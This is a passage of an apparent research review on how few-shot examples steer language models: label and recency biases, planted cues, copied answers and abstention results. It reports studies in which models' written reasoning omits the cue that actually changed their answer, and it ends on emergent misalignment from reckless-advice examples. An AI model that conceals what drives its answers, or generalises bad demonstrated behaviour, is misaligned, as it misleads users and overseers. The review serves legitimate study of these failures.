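Examples can also reverse a preference the model already has. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model tended to avoid option C when the prompt had no examples and to favour it when the prompt had five. Testing a model without examples is therefore a poor way to predict which option it will favour with them.

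### One letter for every answer

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested an extreme label pattern by making (A) the correct answer to every example in a multiple-choice prompt. They then asked the model to write out its reasoning for a new question before answering it. The pattern influenced the answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) summarise these earlier results by saying that models such as GPT-3.5 justified their answers after the fact without mentioning the cues.

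This makes the pattern harder to catch. An author who reads the model's explanation would see an argument about the question itself, ending in a wrong answer, and would probably conclude that the model lacked some knowledge. To find the real cause, she would have to reorder the options in the examples and see whether the answer changed.

If each example's four options are in random order, the correct answers in three examples all have the same letter about 6% of the time, and those in ten examples almost never do. But prompt writers don't always randomise the order. Someone who writes the correct answer first and then invents three wrong ones could easily produce a prompt in which (A) is always right.

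### Repetitive Algebra

In Zhao and colleagues' prompts, the model's preferences for frequent answers and for recent answers could both lead it away from the correct label. Repetitive Algebra, another winning entry in the Inverse Scaling contest, sets these two preferences against each other. In McKenzie and colleagues' sample prompt, nine examples such as "Suppose 73 = a + 34. What is the value of a?" all have the answer 39. The tenth asks for c in 5 = c + −30, which gives 35. The test question then asks for c in −11 = c + −50. The correct answer is again 39, so a model that favors the most recent answer may wrongly give 35.

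A model that solves the equation or copies the most frequent answer will answer 39. Only a model that copies the latest answer will answer 35. A low score is therefore good evidence that the model copies the latest answer, but a high score doesn't show that it can do algebra.

The sample prompt has two more accidental cues, which favor different answers. Its ninth example is the same equation as the test question with "a" in place of "c", so a model could copy that example's answer, 39. But the tenth example is the only one that shares the letter "c" with the test question. An attention head that continues earlier sequences, like the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied, could match "the value of c" to its previous occurrence and make the tenth example's answer, 35, more likely.

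The results on 1,000 such questions differed between model families. Larger versions of GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's early research models tended to do worse, which McKenzie and colleagues attribute to a surprisingly strong preference for the most recent answer. Google's PaLM improved steadily with size, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect. The researchers suggest that the families may have differed in their training data or their ability to do the arithmetic.

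### Hindsight Neglect

A model can follow the patterns described so far without reading the questions. In Hindsight Neglect, the betting task from the same contest, the misleading cue is in the questions. The outcome of every example bet matches its expected value, which is the average result the bettor would get by taking the same bet many times.

In the first example, Michael can play a game with a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of earning $5. He plays and loses $900. The prompt asks whether he made the right decision, and the answer is N, for no. In the second example, David has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance of earning $250. He wins, and the answer is Y. Eight more examples follow, and then a test question in which David takes a bad bet and wins.

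The table compares three rules for answering these questions. The third rule, which McKenzie and colleagues don't discuss, is to check whether the more likely result was a gain.

| Bet | What happened | Expected value | Answer from expected value | Answer from what happened | Answer from the likelier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 91% lose $900, 9% earn $5 | Lost $900 | −$818.55 | N | N | N |
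| Example: 30% lose $5, 70% earn $250 | Earned $250 | +$173.50 | Y | Y | Y |
| Test: 94% lose $50, 6% earn $5 | Earned $5 | −$46.70 | N | Y | N |

The first two rules give the same answers on the examples, but all 315 test questions are conflicting cases, where the outcome and the expected value point to different answers. Each question has only two possible answers, so every wrong answer is the one the unintended pattern gives. A model that guesses should score about 50%, and a model that uses only the outcome should score 0%.

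However, a model could answer the test question correctly by considering only which result is likelier, without calculating the expected value. A bet with a 60% chance of losing $5 and a 40% chance of earning $250 would distinguish the two methods, because a loss is more likely but the expected value is a gain of $97. A high score on questions like the published one shows that a model did not follow the outcome pattern, but it is weaker evidence that the model calculates expected values.

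The wording of the question also counts against the outcome pattern. The prompt asks whether the person made "the right decision", and a careful reader would know that a foolish bet can pay off. The examples alone don't determine the task, but a model that understands the question well enough has a reason to prefer the intended reading. In the inference account, this understanding gives the intended task a higher prior weight.

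### Planted words and styles

Hindsight Neglect tests one pattern in one kind of question. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted many cues in ordinary classification prompts. In a sentiment prompt, for example, they might add "This is a shortcut." to the end of each positive review and leave the negative ones unchanged. Both the added sentence and the review's sentiment then predict the label. At test time, they added the same sentence to negative reviews, so that the cue pointed to the wrong answer.

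The experiments tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, on film reviews, product reviews and offensive posts. Most prompts had four examples. The larger GPT-2 scored 63.5% on one set of film reviews. When the test reviews contained a common word that the examples had paired with the opposite label, its score fell to 22.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Pairing a sentence with a label usually had a larger effect than pairing a word with one.

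Two controls give fairly strong evidence that the added text did little harm by itself and that the large drops in accuracy depended on the link between cue and label in the examples. Accuracy changed by at most 6.4 points when the cue appeared in the examples but not in the test reviews, and by less than 4 points when it appeared in the test reviews but not in the examples.

These drops may understate the gap, because Tang and colleagues compared conflicting cases with ordinary inputs that lacked the cue rather than with agreeing cases, where the cue might have raised the score.

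Writing style is a more realistic accidental cue than a sentence like "This is a shortcut" at the end of every positive review. Tang and colleagues tested it by giving one label's examples a Shakespearean or biblical style. Accuracy also fell noticeably when they reversed the link between style and label at test time. A prompt author could accidentally create a similar pattern by taking complaints from formal letters and praise from social media.

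The position and number of cues mattered too:

- A cue at the end of each text caused the largest drop, and a cue at a random position caused the smallest.
- Repeating the cue within a text made the drop larger.
- With eight examples in the prompt, a cue in only one of them reduced accuracy more than a cue in four.
- Increasing the number of examples from two to eight generally made the drop smaller.

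The third result is strange because, in the inference account, four examples with the cue should provide at least as much evidence for the unintended rule as one. Tang and colleagues take it as a sign that models can pick up a cue from a single appearance, which is plausible but doesn't explain why the effect was larger with one than with four. An author can't assume that a feature is harmless just because it occurs in only one example.

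Tang and colleagues also ranked sets of examples by how accurate they made the models on ordinary test data, and found that even the best sets left the models susceptible to the planted cue. This makes sense, because ordinary test data doesn't measure whether a model handles conflicting cases correctly.

Tang and colleagues then adapted the method to extraction, where the answer is a span of the input. In questions about films, they put the marker "##" around the director's name in the examples. In the test questions, they put it around an actor's name instead, so a model that followed the marker would return the wrong person. Accuracy fell on both extraction datasets, but usually by less than on the classification tasks. They suggest that the marker was less effective because its position varied from text to text.

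### How model size changed the effect

Larger models are generally better at the intended task, but they may also be better at detecting an unintended pattern. On Hindsight Neglect, the smallest models in every family scored close to 50%, but accuracy fell below 50% once training used around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. McKenzie and colleagues explain that small models can neither judge the bets nor pick up the outcome pattern, so they more or less guess, while larger models can use the outcome pattern, which leads them to the wrong answer.

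In some families the trend later reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the contest's tasks on four sizes of PaLM in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest.

| PaLM parameters | Hindsight Neglect | Repetitive Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 46.7% | 22.0% |
| 8 billion | 20.0% | 39.9% |
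| 62 billion | 44.8% | 44.6% |
| 540 billion | 88.3% | 90.6% |

On Hindsight Neglect, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the answer that matched the outcome 80% of the time, while the largest model did so less than 12% of the time. OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern. Their accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues speculate that each of these problems contains a "distractor task" as well as the true one. In their explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, and large models can do the true task and ignore the distractor. The distractor task is to understand how the bet turned out in Hindsight Neglect, and to choose the latest answer in Repetitive Algebra.

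This fits Hindsight Neglect well, but it doesn't fit PaLM's results on Repetitive Algebra. The smallest PaLM chose the latest answer on 78% of those questions, so it was already doing the distractor task rather than guessing. Copying a recent number is presumably easy enough for even a very small model, so PaLM's curve would have only its rising half.

PaLM scored about 45% on Hindsight Neglect at both 1 billion and 62 billion parameters, but probably for different reasons. The smaller model may have been guessing, while the larger one may have judged some bets correctly and followed the outcome on others. Testing bets where the outcome matches the correct answer would help to distinguish the two explanations, since a guessing model would get about half of them right and a model that mixed the two approaches would get nearly all of them right. The smallest PaLM was also trained on 40 billion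 tokens and the others on 780 billion, so they differed in more than size.

Reasoning steps don't reliably protect a model from a pattern in the answers. Wei and colleagues added one solved problem to the Hindsight Neglect prompt, with or without a step-by-step explanation. The explanation raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 14.0% to 56.5% and the largest model's from 86.7% to 97.1%. But on Repetitive Algebra, the same change lowered the largest model's score from 79.3% to 64.5%.

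Tang and colleagues, by contrast, report that larger models are more likely to use planted cues, in both classification and extraction. Their figures support this only in part. The table gives the drop in accuracy for the four OPT models, with classification results averaged over all four datasets.

| OPT parameters | Planted word, classification | Planted sentence, classification | Planted word, finding the director |
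|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 8.8 points | 29.6 points | 15.6 points |
| 2.7 billion | 5.4 points | 30.9 points | 13.9 points |
| 6.7 billion | 9.4 points | 29.5 points | 6.8 points |
| 13 billion | 18.9 points | 32.9 points | 6.6 points |

The effect of a planted word on classification grew with model size, though mostly between the two largest sizes. The effect of a planted sentence hardly changed, and on the director task the effect of a planted word shrank by more than half. The clearest support for the claim that larger models are more affected comes from GPT-2, where a planted word reduced accuracy on reviews by an average of 1.0 point in the smaller model and 33.7 points in the larger one. But the smaller model scored only 50 to 52% to begin with, so it had hardly learned the task.

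In their 2024 survey, Song and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. Drawing on earlier work, they suggest this may be because larger models make more use of the link between inputs and labels.

These findings are easier to reconcile if the effect of model size depends on which improves faster, the ability to do the intended task or the ability to detect the accidental pattern. Even small OPT models could classify reviews well, so extra size could improve little on the intended task and may mainly have helped the model detect the planted word. Judging bets was hard for all but the largest PaLM model, so the biggest increase in size brought a new ability to do the intended task. This is only a guess from a few old model families, but it would explain why no single trend holds across the experiments.

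### Tests on newer models

GPT-2, GPT-3, OPT and PaLM all date from 2022 or earlier, and chat models have since had far more training in following instructions and reasoning. Later tests suggest these patterns still affect some models, though usually less than in the worst of the earlier results.

Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, tried several kinds of prompt on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Shuffling the answer options, or always putting the correct answer at the same letter, consistently changed the models' rankings. This doesn't show that the examples in the prompt caused the change, since a model can favour a letter without any examples.

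Chua and Evans tested three reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, a preview of Qwen's QwQ-32B and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their prompts began with easy multiple-choice questions that had a black square next to each correct option. In the final question, taken from MMLU, the square was next to an option that could be wrong. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) had used nearly the same design, except that the last square was always next to a wrong option.

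Across all the cues Chua and Evans tried, including an expert's opinion and a long argument for one option, the reasoning models typically switched to the suggested answer 10 to 30% of the time, though some models switched less often with particular cues. Without any cue, answers changed 1 to 5% of the time because of random variation or small differences in the prompt, so the cues caused most of the switching.

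Chua and Evans mainly wanted to find out whether the models' written reasoning acknowledged the square's influence, so they looked only at questions where it had changed the answer and used a second model to judge the reasoning. Qwen's reasoning acknowledged the influence 17% of the time, DeepSeek's 25% and Gemini's 35%. The highest rate for a model without this kind of training was 3%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is a clear improvement on the results of Turpin and colleagues, but in most cases the reasoning still left out what had changed the answer.

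Where the reasoning did mention the square, it sometimes included a sensible-looking justification for choosing it. In some of these cases, the model had apparently solved the problem and then overridden its own solution to fit the pattern. Gemini, for example, worked out one answer and then wrote, "I need to select the option marked with the black square", because it took the examples to show what the user wanted. It's debatable whether following the square is a mistake, since someone who marks every correct option with a square might well intend the marks as an answer key, and nothing in the prompt rules that out.

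*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) used the squares test on one Gemma and one Llama model. Both models often answered all the example questions again before the real one, so a program that read only the first line recorded the answer to the first example. Llama's score was 0.065 if these lists counted as no answer, and 0.539 if the experimenters dropped the lists that never reached the real question. Anyone who automates such a test should read some of the raw outputs before trusting the score.

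Examples can also make a model favour one label without any planted cue. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash read conversations between students and an AI tutor and sorted the students by learning style. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o identified 112 of 114 "sensing" learners and none of the 39 "intuitive" ones. Its accuracy was 73.2%, slightly worse than the 74.5% it would have got by always answering "sensing". Both models already favoured "sensing" without examples, and the examples strengthened this preference.

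For another pair of styles, "active" and "reflective", the examples reversed GPT-4o's original preference, much as examples had changed LLaMA's preferred option in 2023. Comparing prompts with and without examples shows that the examples changed the models' preferences, but it doesn't isolate the cause, which could be the frequency or order of the labels, or something in the conversations themselves.

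*RBCorr* (2026) found that several recent open models used labels unevenly when given few-shot prompts. The models leaned towards "no" on yes/no questions and strongly towards option 1 when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Llama 3.1 8B never chose option 2 on that task. Larger and instruction-trained versions usually spread their answers more evenly, although Gemma 3 27B had the strongest preference for option 1. These preferences may come from training rather than from the examples, so the results show that label bias persists but not that demonstrations cause it.

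A worked example that looks like the new question can also mislead reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that when the two share many words, models often treat them as the same problem and copy intermediate steps or even the final conclusion. In the paper's illustration, the example splits the digits 1 to 8 into two four-digit numbers that are as close as possible, and the digits of each add up to about 18. The new question uses the same digits but is about divisibility by 22. The model carried over the split and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18.

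The illustration is less convincing than it seems, because the model's conclusion that both sums are 18 is correct if the new number uses each digit once. The digits then total 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even, because the total is. It can't be 22, since one sum would then be 7 and the smallest possible sum of four different digits is 10, so it must be 0. The model may have copied this step without justifying it, but any mistake must lie elsewhere, for example in ignoring that the last digit has to be even. To show that a pattern from the examples caused an error, the experimenter therefore has to check what the intended task would have given, not only whether the model used the pattern.

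## Answers copied from the text when the task asks for more

When the example answers in a researcher's prompt are copied from the supplied text, the model may pick up the pattern and copy a phrase even when a question requires it to make an inference, combine facts or say that the text doesn't contain the answer.

The prompt could lead to three different habits. The table has an invented test for each.

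| Habit | Passage | Question | Answer the habit gives | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a phrase instead of combining or inferring | The archive holds 300 letters. We removed 40 duplicates before training. | How many letters did they train on? | 300 letters | 260 letters |
| Answering when the passage has no answer | The annotation budget covered 600 posts. | How large was the annotation budget? | 600 posts | The passage doesn't say. |
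| Reusing content from the demonstrations | The labelled corpus contains 900 news articles. | Who labelled the articles? | Two graduate students | The passage doesn't say. |

A model can have one of these habits without the others, so each is worth testing separately. For example, a model that abstains reliably might still answer "300 letters" instead of subtracting the duplicates.

The answer "Two graduate students" comes from the researcher's third demonstration, which asks who labelled some documents. In her demonstrations, each answer comes from its own passage and none repeats an earlier answer, so under the inference account they are evidence against a rule of reusing earlier answers. The mistake fits the copying account better, since attention heads can repeat earlier text.

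### Why reading-comprehension data favour copying

The first two habits may come from the model's training. *Multi-style Generative Reading Comprehension* (2019) describes how most researchers of the time built systems that answered questions about a passage by extracting a span of its text, usually by predicting where the span started and ended. Such a system can't answer "260 letters", because the passage doesn't contain those words. The best systems extracted spans even on MS MARCO and NarrativeQA, two datasets meant for freely worded answers.

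The usual score also rewards copying. It is called F1 and measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is a phrase from the passage, copying that phrase scores 1, while a correct paraphrase can score close to 0. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, point out that "true" scores 0 when the expert wrote "yes". Their best method got 69% of 100 questions from Dasigi and colleagues' research-paper dataset right when they judged the answers by meaning, but its F1 was 32%.

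Many early datasets also gave a system no reason to abstain, because every question had an answer in its passage and a guess could only help. In 2018, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang added unanswerable questions to a popular reading-comprehension dataset to create SQuAD 2.0. According to *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026), a system scores 1 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and 0 for answering one. On an answerable question, it scores 0 for abstaining and otherwise receives the F1 of its answer.

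How people write the questions matters too. Sinha and McDonald used RadQA, a set of questions about radiology reports. Physicians wrote the questions after reading only the referral, and a quarter of the test questions have no answer in the report. Someone who writes a question while looking at the passage is more likely to pick out a phrase and ask about it. The answer is then a phrase copied from the passage, and the question probably borrows words from the same sentence. The researcher may well have written her three demonstrations this way.

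Song and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that language models use words found in both the question and the passage as anchors and tend to extract answers from the text around them. This works well when the correct answer is near the shared words. For example, the question "How long did each model train?" shares "each model" with its passage, and the correct answer, "nine hours", is a few words further on.

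In the invented tests, the same anchors are misleading. "Annotation budget" appears in both the question and the passage, and the nearby "600 posts" looks like a size. The word "letters" leads to "300 letters", but the answer also depends on "40 duplicates", which shares no words with the question.

Older work on summarisation gives some evidence that copying comes from what a model learns in training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), models tuned with a reward based on people's judgements copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR, a set of online posts, and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail news articles. The untuned model's summaries were accurate only 20% of the time, but they were accurate when it copied, so the tuning reinforced copying.

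*FEQA* (2020) compares summarisation models of the same designs trained on different datasets. Models trained on CNN/Daily Mail, where the reference summaries stay close to the articles, copied nearly everything. The same designs copied much less when trained on XSum, whose summaries reword the articles more. This is very direct evidence that copying in the training data leads to copying in the output. But training on these large datasets changed the models' weights, so the result may not carry over to three examples in a prompt.

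### What copied example answers add

A brief search found no controlled study that varied only whether the example answers in a prompt were copied phrases. The claim that the researcher's three copied answers make a model copy more is therefore an inference from experiments with other accidental patterns, the finding by Min and colleagues that examples show a model what answers look like, and the training results above.

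The closest design found is in *LittleLearner* (2026), a paper on language models with deliberately restricted knowledge of school subjects. The experimenters wrote three sets of worked solutions to the same mathematics questions, differing only in reasoning style. In one question, Leo has 27 stones, then 11 are added and 13 taken away. The shortest style used only equations and averaged 99 characters per solution, while the longest used ordinary sentences and averaged 374.

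The model matched the length of its output to the examples but got no better at the mathematics it had not learned. For the chat-tuned version, only the examples in ordinary sentences improved on the zero-shot score, and every other format lowered it. If the researcher's model also imitates the length of her short answers, it may leave out the explanation that a comparison needs, even if it doesn't copy any phrases.

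An experiment on copied answers would be easy to run but harder to interpret. The experimenter could keep the passages and questions and reword only the example answers, changing "Two graduate students" to "A pair of students from the graduate school", so any difference in the output would come from the wording. But the reworded answers would still be facts looked up in the passage, so the experiment would test only whether examples cause word-for-word copying. Testing whether they discourage inference would require replacing some questions with ones that need a calculation or comparison, and the two prompts would then also differ in difficulty and subject.

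### Answering when the passage has no answer

The evidence on abstention is better. Sinha and McDonald tested 13 models from six families, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 614 questions about 104 radiology reports. Of these questions, 460 had an answer in the report and 154 did not. The researchers prompted each model to return the shortest exact span that answered the question or to mark the question unanswerable.

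They ran the test with no examples and then added three examples one at a time. The first two were answerable questions, one about the "Findings" part of a report and one about the "Impression" part. The third was an unanswerable question about gallbladder stones. The accompanying report described a stone in the bile duct of a patient who no longer had a gallbladder, so the text looked relevant but didn't contain the answer.

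Sinha and McDonald measured the false-answer rate, which is the share of unanswerable questions that a model answered, and the over-abstention rate, which is the share of answerable questions that it declined. The table gives both rates averaged over all 13 models and for Llama 4 Scout, which changed most.

| Examples in the prompt | False answers, average | Over-abstention, average | False answers, Scout | Over-abstention, Scout |
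|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 11.7% | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| One answerable | 18.3% | 10.8% | 40.3% | 5.4% |
| Two answerable | 17.1% | 10.5% | 34.4% | 4.8% |
| Two answerable, one unanswerable | 14.3% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 18.5% |

Scout showed the effect the researcher should worry about, answering 40.3% of the unanswerable questions after a single answerable example, up from 26.0%. Adding the unanswerable example cut this to 12.3%. Most other models barely changed. The average false-answer rate for the other 12 models was 16.8% with no examples, 15.6% with two answerable ones and 14.5% with all three, so there is no sign that answerable examples led to more false answers across this group.

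That may be because the prompt explicitly allowed the model to abstain. The researcher's instruction is only "Answer the question about the passage", so her model would have to infer that it may abstain. Her examples could have a larger effect than the ones in this experiment, but Sinha and McDonald's results can't confirm that.

The same figures also give the gap in accuracy between agreeing and conflicting cases. If the unintended pattern is "always answer", the answerable questions are agreeing cases and the unanswerable ones are conflicting cases. Accuracy on the decision whether to answer is 100% minus the over-abstention rate for agreeing cases and 100% minus the false-answer rate for conflicting cases, so the gap is the false-answer rate minus the over-abstention rate. It averaged 5.8 points with no examples, 6.6 with two answerable examples and 0.1 with all three.

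More than half of the gap's fall from 6.6 points to 0.1 came from the models doing worse on answerable questions. Their accuracy on those questions fell by 3.7 points, while their accuracy on unanswerable ones rose by 2.8. Scout's gap went from 29.6 points to −6.2, so it then made the wrong decision more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones.

Across all 13 models Sinha and McDonald tested, the unanswerable example removed 73 false answers and added 18. Scout accounted for 34 of the net reduction of 55. The example also caused 272 new abstentions on answerable questions. In about three-quarters of these, the model's answer without the example had an F1 of at least 0.5, so the models lost roughly three good answers for every false answer removed. When a model answered a question both with and without the example, the quality of its answer hardly changed.

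The example therefore seems to have made the models more likely to abstain in general, but not much better at identifying unanswerable questions. Over-abstention rose in 12 of the 13 models, while false answers fell in only seven. This resembles the label biases that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. The unanswerable example was always last in the prompt, so a bias towards the most recent answer could explain part of the rise in abstention.

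The experiment was also limited to one fixed set of examples, and the prompt with the unanswerable example had more examples than the others. Sinha and McDonald therefore can't tell whether the effect came from adding a third example or from that example being unanswerable, or whether a different unanswerable example would have worked better. For instance, a question about something the report never mentions might make models less cautious about answerable questions than a near miss does.

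An overall score would have hidden all of this. The average F1 was 0.692 with no examples and 0.693 with all three, although with the examples the models gave fewer false answers and abstained more often on answerable questions. Models with similar scores also behaved differently. With no examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick had F1 scores of 0.717 and 0.710, but Sonnet answered 11.7% of the unanswerable questions and Maverick answered 22.7%.

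A simple vote between models did better than the unanswerable example. Sinha and McDonald kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models also answered the question. When applied to answers from the prompt without examples, the vote lowered the average false-answer rate by 4.0 points and raised over-abstention by only 1.0. The decision to abstain can evidently improve a good deal without better extraction, though running 13 models for each question takes a lot of compute.

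*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses example answers to control how often models decline factual questions. Its prompts differ in how strongly the instruction encourages refusal and in the proportion of examples answered "UNANSWERED". Because the two change together, the design can't measure how much the examples contribute. But the paper treats the mix of examples as a way to set a model's general willingness to refuse, which fits what Sinha and McDonald found.

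More capable models aren't necessarily better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading models on 20 datasets and found that size had almost no effect on average abstention. Interventions that improved reasoning made answers more accurate but abstention worse. *Abstain-R1* (2026) likewise found that larger models and stronger reasoners were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions. It also found that a model with 3 billion parameters became competitive with much larger ones after training aimed at abstention.

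In Sinha and McDonald's results, some newer models were also more likely to answer. With one answerable example, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 18.8% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 11.7% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. But both also declined fewer of the questions that the report did answer. Opus 5 declined 4.3% of these and Sonnet 4.5 declined 11.3%, so the better choice depends on which error does more harm.

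SQuAD 2.0 also remains difficult. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) reports a training method that resulted in correct abstention rates of 71.59% for a Qwen3 model and 73.04% for a Llama model. Even after training on this kind of question, the models apparently still answered more than a quarter of the questions that had no answer.

### Reusing content from the demonstrations

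Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that GPT-3 often repeated one of the four example answers in its prompt when asked for a fact. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) defines a copying error as a wrong answer that is also the answer to one of the examples. In the paper's illustration, the task is to count the vowels in a name, and the prompt gives the answers 2 for "New York" and 1 for "Lyon". The correct answer for "Florida" is 3, so 1 or 2 would be a copying error.

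This definition works better for some tasks than for others. A model that miscounts the vowels in "Florida" could easily answer 2 without copying it from an example. But a model that should put a word in lower case is very unlikely to produce a word from one of the examples by chance. Ali and colleagues counted errors on three tasks of this second kind: converting words to lower case, forming plurals and forming the "-ing" form of verbs. Most of the errors made by the three small models they tested (GPT2-Small, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B) were copying errors.

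They then used the vowel task to find individual neurons that favoured copying and set their weights to zero. This also improved results on a range of other tasks, which suggests that some of the copying came from a general tendency rather than the specific task.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses made-up words with made-up endings to test whether a model applies the rules in the prompt or copies part of the closest example. In one prompt, "-or" means big, "-il" means small, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The prompt also includes examples of three of the four combinations, such as "zud-or-um" for one big zud. The model then has to form the word for many big wugs. Applying the rules gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

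Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 open models. Six models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, eight gave the correct answer at least that much, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rules.

To find out which part of the prompt mattered, the researchers stopped each model from attending to selected words when it produced its answer. In the models that copied, blocking the ending of the closest example had a larger effect than blocking the requested value, "many". The reverse was true in the models that applied the rules.

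They also trained a 360-million-parameter model not to attend to the closest ending. This almost eliminated that attention in the heads they had selected, but the model still never produced the correct form. Preventing copying doesn't help much if the model can't work out the answer. The same could be true of the researcher's letters, where a model that no longer returned "300 letters" would still have to recognise that it needed to subtract 40.

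This experiment uses artificial words, and the model doesn't read a passage. An anecdote on OpenAI's developer forum is closer to the researcher's case. In *Few-shot examples "leaking" into responses in Q&A system*, a developer describes a GPT-3.5 assistant for financial questions. It had strict instructions to use only the latest data and to return "answer not found" if the data had no answer, but it occasionally gave facts from the examples instead. Nobody in the thread measured how often this happened or tested the suggested fixes.

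The anecdote does suggest a good test. Content reused from the examples is easiest to detect when one of them answers the question but the new passage doesn't, as with the question about who labelled the news articles. A model passes if it abstains. If it answers "900 news articles", it has copied from the new passage, and if it answers "Two graduate students", it has reused the example. The experimenter should also ask the question without any examples, in case the model would have guessed "graduate students" anyway.

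### A case where demonstrations helped

Examples can also correct answers that are not informative enough. One task for Reppert and colleagues at Ought, which developed the AI research assistant Elicit, was to describe how well participants in randomised medical trials kept to the treatment. They had to do this separately for 135 arms (groups that each received a particular treatment), but the papers gave information about adherence for only 56.

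The baseline tried to choose the single most relevant paragraph of a paper, then gave it to text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 model that Si and colleagues had also tested. The prompt included an instruction to give all the information in the excerpt about the answer, or to reply that the excerpt didn't mention it. This method got 53% of the answers right. Most errors came from choosing the wrong paragraph, which led the model to reply that there was no information about adherence when the paper did contain some.

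Reppert and colleagues first improved how paragraphs were selected. For each paragraph, they measured the probability that the language model assigned to a sentence saying the excerpt didn't mention the answer. A low probability suggested that the paragraph contained an answer. They then passed several such paragraphs to the next step instead of one. Finally, they added demonstrations, each with a question, a supporting paragraph and an answer written by an expert.

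The table gives the results for adherence and three other tasks: identifying a paper's experiments, identifying a trial's arms, and answering questions from the dataset by Dasigi and colleagues.

| Method | Adherence | Experiments | Trial arms | Questions about language-processing papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53% | 40% | 55% | 38% |
| Better selection | 61% | 55% | 78% | 55% |
| Better selection and demonstrations | 70% | 70% | 86% | 69% |

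On adherence, accuracy rose from 53% to 70%. The demonstrations accounted for 9 of those 17 percentage points, or about 12 more correct answers. The full rise was statistically significant in a test that treated each answer as independent. But arms from the same paper are not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the test implies.

The instruction asked for everything relevant, and the examples helped partly by showing how much detail to give, including numbers. For a trial in nursing homes, the zero-shot answer was that both groups had good compliance. With examples, the answer added that participants took in about 400 kcal a day, which the expert's answer also included.

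Using only positive demonstrations worked better than including negative ones. Reppert and colleagues made the negative demonstrations from paragraphs that the experts hadn't marked as evidence, assuming that these paragraphs didn't answer the question. Many of them did, so those demonstrations wrongly showed the model abstaining. Because the problem was these mislabelled examples, the result is not evidence against correctly labelled negative demonstrations.

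On adherence, the best method missed less information than the baseline but made more errors of other kinds. False reports that a paper had no information fell from 51 to 18, and answers that left out information fell from three to none. But the method answered for 12 of the 79 arms with no information, up from six. Answers with irrelevant details rose from one to six, and answers to the wrong question rose from none to four. The positive examples may have encouraged the model to answer and to say more, but the new selection step, which gave the model more text to draw on, could equally explain these changes.

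One of the four answers to the wrong question is a good example of an extraction-like answer. The expert had inferred that adherence was probably 100%, because the study lasted two hours and began straight after participants were assigned to their groups. The model instead reported that the participants were sober at the start, received their drinks and watched a documentary about South Africa. These details came from the paper, but answering the question required working out what they implied.

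The questions from Dasigi and colleagues' dataset are the closest match to the researcher's prompt, and demonstrations raised accuracy on them from 55% to 69%. This is a good reason to use examples for this kind of question, but her own set might not help as much. Reppert and colleagues chose their examples at random from the dataset, so those examples probably included "yes", "no" and freely worded answers, not just extracts like hers.

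## Examples read as behaviour to continue

The patterns described so far affected answers to questions like those in the examples, but examples can also teach a model a way of behaving that it carries over to unrelated subjects. The clearest evidence comes from deliberately bad examples. When a prompt contains examples of an assistant giving reckless financial advice, followed by a question about coping with loneliness, some models give reckless advice about loneliness too.

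Researchers call it emergent misalignment when a model picks up a narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly elsewhere. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit the first reports to Betley and colleagues (2025), who saw it in models after fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues (2026) then produced it with examples in a prompt.

Unlike the researcher's examples, these are not all correct, but they leave the same kind of ambiguity. Eight pieces of reckless financial advice fit both the rule "be reckless about money" and the rule "be reckless". The two rules lead to different behaviour only on subjects other than money, which none of the examples covers.

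### The same advice as demonstrations and as documents

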